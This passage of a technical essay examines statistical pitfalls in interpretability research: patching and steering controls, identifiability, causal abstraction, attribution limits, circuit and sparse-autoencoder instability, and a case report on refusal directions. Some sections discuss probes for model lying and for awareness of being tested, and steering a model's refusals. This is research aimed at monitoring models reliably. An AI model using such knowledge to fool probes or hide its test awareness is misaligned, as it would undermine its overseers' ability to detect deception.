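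Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units makes the "wrong" direction the obvious path and the "right" one accidental. The small network shows that the effect can occur, but it cannot show which description of a network is true. For GPT-2, they rely on the additional assumption that components such as attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, amounts to finding nothing. They warn that a fall in the score gap can be large without mattering. If the model's probability for the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the gap falls by about half. The warning is fair, but it does not describe GPT-2, whose average gap favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% in the gap cuts that to about 6 to 1.

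Their criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger, because that experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces "Rome" would pass. The experiment with names did use new names and sentences for testing.

When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, they got switching rates of about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, so the two groups agree on where the position signal is. The warning about learned directions still holds. Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, so that it contained nothing learned about names, and the search still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than before. A successful patch along a learned direction therefore shows that changing the activations there can control the output, but a claim that the network uses the direction needs more evidence. Researchers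 can check by patching the whole component, or by working in the residual stream at the last token, where information from earlier components cannot bypass the patch.

### Backup pathways and random directions

A patch with no effect can mislead too. When McGrath and colleagues removed components from language models, later components sometimes changed in ways that made up for the loss, which they called the hydra effect. GPT-2 has backup heads like this for the name task. Unlike A and B in the "or" circuit, a backup component may do nothing until another is removed, so a researcher who records only normal runs will not notice it. To account for backups, she can remove several components at once, or hold later components at their normal values while she removes an earlier one.

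Some signals appear only when several components act together. Wu and colleagues found that patching any single head in layer 8 switched 0% of answers. Patching the two most important heads together switched less than 20%, and patching the layer's whole attention output switched about 48%. The zeros may partly come from the measure, which counts only changed answers and so misses a head that pushes the model part of the way towards the wrong name. A patch can also have no effect for simpler reasons, such as the output already being saturated or the information having moved elsewhere in the network before the patch.

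Steering has the opposite problem, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. A researcher who steers with a supposed honesty direction should therefore also steer with random directions of the same length. As with null models, she needs at least 19 random directions to reach a p-value of 0.05. Random directions may be too weak a control, since most hardly resemble the ways activations normally vary. The difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts is a stricter control.

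If a search found the direction, the control must include the same search, just as a researcher who picks the best of 80 layers must also pick the best layer of the null model. Makelov and colleagues' MLP with random weights provides this control. The 46.7% result looks like a discovery when compared with no effect, but the same search did better with the random weights, which contained nothing to discover.

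Random directions also provide a baseline for comparing directions. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive and compared it with the one that the search had found in the residual stream. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. The direction from the search also had 91% of its length in the dimensions that these heads read, compared with about half for a random direction. The calculated direction comes from the heads' attention scores rather than from a search for patches that work, so the agreement supports the claim that the network uses the direction that the search found.

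### When several explanations fit

More careful experiments would not have settled every part of this dispute, because some of the competing descriptions fit the same results. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines it for neural networks through three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations a researcher will consider, and how she scores errors. An explanation is identifiable if it has the lowest error and any explanation that ties with it differs only in ways she has agreed to ignore.

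The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings | A probe's best layer changes with a new set of prompts |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation considered fits badly | A linear probe looks for a property that the network stores in a curved form |
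| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce a model's answers |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe's accuracy becomes evidence that the network computes a property |

The sentiment results from a random BERT showed both the first failure and the last. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only estimation error. A thousand more prompts will give a more precise value for a probe's accuracy, but that accuracy still won't measure what the network computes.

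Non-identifiability has two sources. The first is underspecification, where the data are too limited to distinguish the candidates. In Jayabahu's game with the secret bit, for example, ally trials cannot distinguish a probe that reads the bit from one that reads the answer.

The second source is overdetermination in the network itself. In the "or" circuit, A and B are each enough to produce the output. Suppose an explanation names the units that matter, and a researcher tests it by setting all the others to 0. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass, because the network still produces the same output on every input. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between "A alone" and "B alone", because A and B are interchangeable.

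An intervention does separate them. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the circuit outputs 1. "B alone" wrongly predicts 0, because A has no effect under that explanation. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves "A and B".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends considering fewer explanations to reduce underspecification, and asking more questions to reduce overdetermination. Considering fewer explanations is not always enough. Both probes in Jayabahu's game are linear, so allowing only linear probes would not have settled which to choose, and rival trials were needed. Asking more questions is safer in one respect, because if one of the candidates is exactly right, a new question can eliminate rivals but cannot add any.

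It is obvious which interventions to try in the "or" circuit, but nobody knows how to find them in a large network, where a second pathway may be active only on some inputs. Even small networks are difficult. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the exhaustive searches in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including explanations for random networks.

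### Any algorithm can fit any network

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It matches each step of the algorithm, such as "work out which name comes first", to some part of the network's activations. The algorithm describes the network if changing the result of a step and making the corresponding change to the activations always lead to the same output.

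To test this, researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the step. They replace the values of those coordinates with the values from another input, convert the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does under the same swap. Patching along a direction is the case where the map is a rotation, and therefore linear.

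The theory does not require a linear map, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task describes every network that meets five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
2. Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
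3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If no two inputs share an activation, a flexible enough map can identify each input exactly. If every output can be produced by some activation, the map can convert the swapped coordinates into an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, much as an overly powerful probe memorises its labels. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

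*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that Sutter and colleagues proved this for random networks, but the fifth condition excludes any random network that cannot do the task. The evidence on random networks is experimental. Sutter and colleagues compared Pythia language models of four sizes with an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. With random weights and a flexible map, models of every size matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. The largest model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, yet a flexible map was almost perfect at every stage. A linear map came close to perfect only when that model was fully trained.

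The theorem does not cover methods that restrict the map, such as patching whole components or patching along directions. Testing on new material also helps, since a flexible map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. A linear map's result that holds for new names is therefore much better evidence than a flexible map's perfect score. It is still not conclusive, because even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

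A map restricted to linear functions can miss information that networks store in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This is some evidence that such storage is rare in large language models, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss it. Patching along directions therefore assumes, as linear probes do, that the property has a direction.

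### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that, like these two, are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method's score for a feature depends only on that feature's function.

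These properties don't guarantee that a method shows how the output would change if a feature changed, which users often want to know. Consider two models with a single feature and a baseline of 0. The first outputs x. The second outputs 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. If x then rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.8.

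Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability q is right with probability q about rising models and 1 − q about falling ones, and these two probabilities add up to 1. No rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher sum.

The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline lying outside the range that the question concerns. It also requires that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet. The proof concerns the worst case, which need not be typical, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

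The proof does not apply to linear models, which are too simple, and it does not rule out every method for other models. The gradient, the slope of the output at the input, is 1 for the first example model and −2 for the second, so it gives the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Patching does this with activations. That is a good reason to prefer it to gradient-based estimates of its effect, because swapping in an activation from another prompt is rarely a small change.

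In a different impossibility result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups avoid the problem. The "or" circuit has a similar difficulty, because no division of credit between A and B shows that either alone would have been enough. A score for the pair does not require dividing the credit.

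### Matching the claim to the evidence

The last of the four failures, measuring one thing and claiming another, is the easiest to fix because it needs no new experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims with a ladder of three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
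|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does an activation predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether this layer produces refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt on which the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

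Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next level. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions of their features at the level of association, although researchers often use them to say which concept a feature stands for. Removing a circuit and steering a model's awareness of being tested both give evidence at the level of intervention, but neither shows that the researcher has found the one place where the behaviour originates.

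Researchers can test some counterfactual claims about neural networks directly, although some researchers regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Nobody can give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and, apart from random sampling, see exactly what the model would have done. The rerun doesn't show whether she has described the change correctly. She may say that she raised the model's belief that the request was harmful, when she actually raised its tendency to refuse any request.

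If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of examples, no method can separate them using those examples alone. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference.

An intervention can be confounded by the examples used to define it. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation for honest answers from the average for lies, and every lie in her set followed an instruction to deceive. Adding the resulting direction may well make the model lie, while random directions of the same length may do nothing. She still cannot tell whether she has changed something specific to lying or reproduced the effect of the instruction. To find out, she needs examples in which the lie or the instruction is present without the other, as she would to test a lie probe.

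## Repeated readings, error bars and agreement between instruments

To find out how much a result depends on chance, a researcher has to repeat the measurement after changing something that should not matter, such as the sample of prompts or the random seed that set the instrument's starting weights. Repeatability is how closely the same instrument's readings match across these repeats, while agreement is how closely different instruments' readings of the same property match.

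Repeating a measurement shows how much the readings vary, but not whether they share a bias. Suppose every reading is the true value plus a fixed error of 0.10 and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The average of n readings has a standard error of 0.20/√n, which is 0.10 for 4 readings and 0.01 for 400. The average of 400 readings will still be about 0.10 too high, and its narrow error bar will exclude the true value. Similarly, if every lie used to train and test a probe followed an instruction to deceive, the probe may be detecting the instruction instead of the lie, and testing it on more such lies will not reveal the error.

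### A unit for a neuron's response

Most activation readings are reported without error bars. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) presents a method that supplies them for measurements of how strongly individual neurons respond to a named concept, such as Python's "for" loop. A neuron's response varies with the prompt's variable names, length and surrounding code, so the average depends on which prompts the researcher chose. The method therefore starts with a written description of the population of prompts. A program generates prompts from this description, drawing names, nesting, length and nearby code at the rates found in a large collection of real code, and logs every draw.

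There are three sets of prompts. Set A contains the construct in its own role, for example "for" at the start of a loop. Set B contains the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment or a longer name. Set C is ordinary code, drawn without regard to any construct, and shows how each neuron normally behaves. If a neuron's activation on set C has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ at a given kind of position, an activation x becomes

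z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

A neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. If a neuron has a normal mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5, and its activation averages 4.2 on set A and 3.2 on set B, then its average z values are 2.4 and 0.4, and its entry is 2. The same raw difference of 1.0 in a neuron with a spread of 10 would give an entry of 0.1.

To measure the noise, the program draws sets A and B a second time and computes a second profile. The distance between the two profiles is

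d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. This is the ordinary straight-line distance after scaling both profiles to length 1. If the two batteries of prompts give profiles with a cosine of 0.98, the noise unit is √0.04 = 0.2. If profiles from two checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, have a cosine of 0.92, they are √0.16 = 0.4 apart, or two noise units.

The two batteries are not fully independent, because both use the same eight basic forms of each construct and change only the names and surrounding code. The noise unit therefore leaves out variation from the choice of forms, so two noise units are weaker evidence than two standard errors. Wilam found that correcting for noise with this unit produced impossible agreement scores, above 1, for about 150 constructs. The method now computes its error bars by resampling the eight forms.

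*From Stories to Features* (2026) used a simpler method to estimate noise for 1,036 concept directions in three models. It computed each direction twice, from separate halves of the stories written for that concept. Every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

### Nine checks on a code model

Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons of the kind the method reads. The program built batteries for 188 Python constructs. Nineteen failed a preliminary check that the model receives the same token at the reading position in at least 80% of prompts, which left 169. Many of the failures were operators and other symbols that the tokenizer merges with neighbouring characters.

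Nine further checks test the instrument itself. A battery must pass two of them, 7a and 7b, before anyone reads a profile. The other seven determine which claims the profiles can support.

| Check | Question | Result on the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Second draw | Do both batteries give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| 2. Number of prompts | How many prompts are enough? | Median of 56 out of 720 |
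| 3. Length | Do longer prompts change the profile? | Yes, for more than 5% of neurons in eight statements |
| 4. Mixture | Do other proportions of names, nesting and so on change it? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| 5. Error bars | Do they cover the difference between batteries? | Too narrow for 33 constructs |
| 6. Companions | Do sets A and B have the same constructs nearby? | No, for all eight statements tested |
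| 7a. Shuffled labels | Is the real profile larger than one from shuffled A and B labels? | Yes, at least 7.2 times the null's 95th percentile |
| 7b. Split halves | Is it larger than the difference between two halves of one set? | Yes, at least 6.0 times the null's 95th percentile |
| 8. Minimum spread | Does the lower limit on σ₀ matter? | Very little, at most 0.035 noise units |

Profiles from batteries with different mixtures of code are not comparable, because changing the mixture alone usually moves a profile further than a new draw does. Profiles of the eight length-sensitive statements, which include "for" and "with", are not comparable across prompts of different lengths. For the eight statements in check 6, a profile partly reflects the other constructs nearby. Removing the difference in nearby constructs moved the profile by 2.95 noise units for "for" and 5.50 for "with".

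Checkpoints can still be compared because they all receive the same prompts. The median profile moved 8.56 noise units over 1,000 steps early in training and 3.56 units over 1,000 steps later in training.

Only 31 of the 169 constructs have been through the two gates. Wilam has not tried the method on a second model, the residual stream or long prompts, and has not compared the generated prompts with real code. High repeatability also has to be judged against a baseline, because the two batteries' profiles had a typical cosine of about 0.71 even on networks with random weights.

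Removing the neurons gives better evidence that they matter. For each of 16 constructs, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons with the largest entries. In 14 cases, this harmed the model's predictions more than zeroing random sets of the same size did on average.

A program can parse Python to determine whether a prompt contains a loop, but the method would be hard to extend to lying because no program can decide which answers belong in a set of lies.

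### Circuits from resampled data

Circuits are much less repeatable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.561, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they shared about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared connections.

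The settings of the search can matter even more. In a task where the model has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both circuits differed from the full model's answers on about 20% of inputs, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. The lowest index in the same comparison, 0.071, is less informative because it comes from two tiny circuits that shared one connection and each differed from the full model's answers on at least 69% of inputs.

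Some of this instability comes from the gradient-based shortcuts that most searches use to estimate each connection's effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) devised a shortcut with which circuits from resampled data overlapped at least as much as with other shortcuts, but rewording the prompts still changed the circuits. In GPT-2 Small, sentence templates for the same grammar task fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so a search that averages over templates may describe none of them well.

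Circuits that overlap little can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

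By this standard, the lack of overlap between templates is not enough to show that the model computes the answer in different ways. A stronger test would be to run the circuit from one group of templates on sentences from the other.

### Sparse autoencoder features from another seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of features were shared between SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained SAEs with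 nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had accurate automated descriptions, so an accurate description does not mean that a feature will recur in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from another model and requires only the decoder directions to match. Removing the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

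For example, one SAE might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the two SAEs share no directions at a threshold of 0.7.

Repeatability also depends on how many features may be active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three sparsity settings. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features had a match in both other runs, compared with 56% at 128 active features and 3% at 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUC of 0.87, which features would recur, so a researcher can identify features that are unlikely to recur without retraining.

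SAEs with similar performance scores can still have very different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well but shared only 2% of its features with the 500-million-token SAE under a strict matching rule. At 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

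Even a feature that recurs in every run may reflect a bias in the data. Paulo and Belrose used the same text in the same order for every seed, as did Lim and colleagues. If that text contains few refusals, rerunning with new seeds will not reveal that the dictionary lacks a good feature for refusing.

### A precise reading of the wrong thing

Measurements of test awareness are a clear example of high repeatability with a large bias. A common instrument subtracts the average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each framing and combined them into all 36 possible pairs, using the same task texts throughout.

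When the framing stayed the same, directions from separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Between different pairs of framings, the cosine was only 0.375. By the distance formula above, these cosines correspond to distances of 0.03 and 1.12, so changing the framing moved the direction about 35 times as far as changing the task texts. A researcher who used one framing and resampled the texts would report a tiny error bar that leaves out the variation from framing.

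The choice of framing can also reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between the test-awareness score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. That may be partly because the four models have similar levels of test awareness, but a single framing is still not enough to rank them.

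Noël also estimated how much additional data would improve the reliability of comparisons between models. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, the usual design scores 0.018. Unlimited task texts would raise the score to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

A second instrument can expose a bias that it does not share. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several properties with several instruments and correlating every set of readings with every other. The result is a multitrait-multimethod table. Suppose a researcher uses a probe and a verbaliser to score the same 500 answers for lying and for test awareness, and gets these invented correlations:

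| | Probe, lying | Probe, test awareness | Verbaliser, lying | Verbaliser, test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, lying | 0.95 | | | |
| Probe, test awareness | 0.70 | 0.93 | | |
| Verbaliser, lying | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.85 | |
| Verbaliser, test awareness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The diagonal shows how well each reading correlates with a repeat of itself. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses such a table for ergonomic assessments, lists the criteria. The diagonal should have the highest values, as it does here. Different instruments should agree about the same property (convergent validity), and the correlations of 0.45 and 0.50 meet this criterion. Readings of different properties should have lower correlations than these (discriminant validity). The values of 0.30 and 0.25 are lower, but 0.70 and 0.65 are not.

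The probe's scores for lying therefore resemble its own scores for test awareness more than they resemble the verbaliser's scores for lying. Both sets of probe scores may depend on something else, such as how formal the text is. Or the model may actually lie more when it suspects a test, so the researcher should choose answers in which lying and test awareness vary independently.

Even good results in the table would not rule out a bias that both instruments share, such as sensitivity to answer length.

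High agreement between language models used as raters can be misleading. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the human consensus. The two human raters had initially agreed with each other at about 0.59, so the models were not clearly worse than a person. The models agreed more closely with one another partly because they made the same kinds of classification error.

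### Several instruments on one model

Few studies apply several activation-based instruments to the same property in the same model, and neither of the following papers reports a complete multitrait-multimethod table for such instruments. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) covers discriminant validity for only one kind, probes, which were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on unrelated ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod table, but for questionnaire answers rather than activations.

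*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports that a linear probe and the Tuned Lens, which converts activations into word predictions, gave the same label on 86–92% of samples in one task. The Tuned Lens was trained without the task's labels, so the comparison is fairly independent. However, the probe labeled only 11–21% of samples positive, so an instrument that labeled every sample negative would have agreed with it on 79–89%. Agreement was 93–96% in a second task, but there one method supplied the other's training labels.

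Shared assumptions can be harder to notice than shared labels. In *Don't Ask* (2026), an outside judge found that steering along probe directions for internal states changed the model's text in the intended way. The effect grew with steering strength in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept. But the probe and the steering used the same direction, so a direction derived from confounded examples could pass both tests. The three instruments that Donnelly and colleagues compared for measuring test awareness differed more from one another.

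Disagreement between instruments also needs careful interpretation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) looked for the best direction for detecting a concept and the best direction for steering with it, while holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. The paper tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction was closer than the best probing direction to the plain difference between class averages.

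This can happen even when both instruments concern the same property. Suppose two numbers each differ by 1 on average between true and false answers, and vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 1. The best linear probe weights each number by its average difference divided by its variance. This gives the direction (0.25, 1), which puts little weight on the noisier number. But steering has to change both numbers equally to move an average false answer to the average true one.

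The difference between two directions can also have no effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many steering directions at one layer produce equivalent behaviour. A low cosine between two instruments' directions is therefore weak evidence that they measure different properties. It is more informative to compare the instruments' scores on the same answers, including answers where the likely confounds would push the scores in the opposite direction from the property.

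## A case report of six measurement errors and their corrections

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurement errors from a single research programme, whereas such errors in interpretability usually come to light when one group checks another's work. The research used four open models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) to study what a chat model's refusals depend on.

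One question was whether refusal is related to the model's representation of morality. The refusal direction is the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it answers. Both averages use activations at the decision token, a control token just before the answer. The moral subspace contains every linear combination of three directions, each the difference between average activations on moral and neutral passages from one dataset. A moral passage might describe a woman who returns extra change, while its neutral partner describes a woman who counts her change.

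If v is a direction of length 1 and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are perpendicular axes of the subspace, the share of v's length inside it is

projection = √((v·u₁)² + (v·u₂)² + (v·u₃)²)

Dot products of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 give a projection of 0.14. To judge whether that is small, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with a null and a positive control. The null consists of random directions with the same variances and correlations as the model's activations. The positive control is the projection of each moral direction onto the subspace formed by the other two, which should be high.

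### A positive control below its null

At OLMo's decision token, the moral directions used as a positive control had projections of only 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. Because even the moral directions did no better than random ones, a low projection there was not evidence that a direction had nothing to do with morality.

The cause was that activations at this token vary along few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which neuroscientists also use. If the activations from many prompts form a cloud with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along its perpendicular axes, then

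PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give 10, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as "softer" than the rank, which counts every dimension that has any variance at all. These are the values for the four models:

| Model | Decision token | Words of the text |
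|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 40–63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 33–42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 27–97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | Not measured |

A random direction in 14.7 equal dimensions typically has a projection of √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace. In all 4,096 dimensions of OLMo's residual stream, the figure would be 0.03. The moral directions were therefore about as close to the moral subspace as typical random directions. The 0.557 figure is the null's 95th percentile, not its typical value, so it doesn't support Reblitz-Richardson's claim that the moral directions were further from the subspace than random directions.

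Reblitz-Richardson corrected the error by dropping this test at the decision token and instead comparing the refusal direction with a moral judgement direction taken from the same token. Their cosine similarity was 0.10, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, which is too strong because nearly 30% of random pairs of directions in 15 equal dimensions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10. A cosine of 0.3 would also have been below the null's 95th percentile, so the test could only have detected a strong link.

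The original test does work on activations averaged over the words of a passage. A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports a positive control of 0.52 to 0.64 and a null 95th percentile of 0.26 for these activations. The refusal direction's projection is 0.14. However, that direction still comes from the decision token, so its projection could be low partly because the position changed.

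Reblitz-Richardson at first rejected any position with a participation ratio below 30. This threshold is too strict for small samples, because the ratio for n prompts cannot exceed n − 1. The revised rule compares the ratio with its value after shuffling each dimension's readings among the prompts, which keeps each dimension's variance but removes the correlations between dimensions. At the decision tokens, the ratio was only 4–8% of its shuffled value. Even the revised rule would wrongly reject GPT-OSS's decision token, where the positive control (0.53) exceeds the null (0.48). The deciding test is therefore the comparison between the positive control and the null.

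### One oversized dimension

The second error was a false alarm. Reblitz-Richardson measured variance in Llama on the words of the text instead of at the decision token, and found that dimension 788 held 32% of it, which cast doubt on every geometric result for the model. At the decision token, scaling each dimension to equal variance lowered the null only from 0.148 to 0.114. The null would have fallen much further if one dimension had dominated there, so the decision-token results were not contaminated.

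Such outliers are common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied massive activations, extreme values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, two early blocks add them to the residual stream and two late blocks cancel them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that these activations appear mostly at the first token or at delimiters. A single figure for a whole model can therefore misrepresent any particular position.

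The third error was a null threshold so high that almost no result could exceed it. In Qwen, dimension 458 accounted for 59% of the variance, so random directions drawn to match the activations nearly all lay along that dimension. The 95th percentile of their projection onto the moral subspace was 0.92, compared with 0.26 in OLMo, whose largest dimension accounted for 1.4% of the variance. A real overlap with the moral subspace in Qwen would therefore have looked like chance. The warning sign was that the threshold was so close to its maximum of 1.

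Suppose three dimensions have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, and two random draws are (12, 0.5, −1) and (−8, 1, 0.3). The absolute value of their cosine is 0.99 because the first dimension dominates the calculation. Dividing each number by its dimension's standard deviation reduces it to 0.35.

Reblitz-Richardson scaled the activations in this way, and the participation ratio rose from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson also tested OLMo, which has no such outlier, and reached the same conclusion with and without scaling. This suggests that scaling does not distort results for models without the outlier, but it does not show that scaling gives the right answer for Qwen.

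Qwen's original value of 1.0 is surprisingly low. If one dimension held 59% of the variance and many small, unrelated ones shared the rest, the ratio would be about 1/0.59² = 2.9. Sun and colleagues found that the affected dimensions rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so several of them can act as a single axis. Qwen's much higher values in the table probably come from a sample without these extreme tokens.

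A second way to repair the null is to remove each dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one test, the two repairs led to opposite conclusions:

| Repair | Refusal direction | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Scale every dimension | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Remove the largest dimensions | 0.21 | 0.45–0.55 |

The refusal direction's projection hardly changed, but the controls moved from below it to above it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that neither repair is reliable here and recommends measuring at a position without outliers, such as the decision token in chat format. But for Qwen, that position has too few dimensions for the same test, so the disagreement is unresolved.

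### A sum that should have been 1

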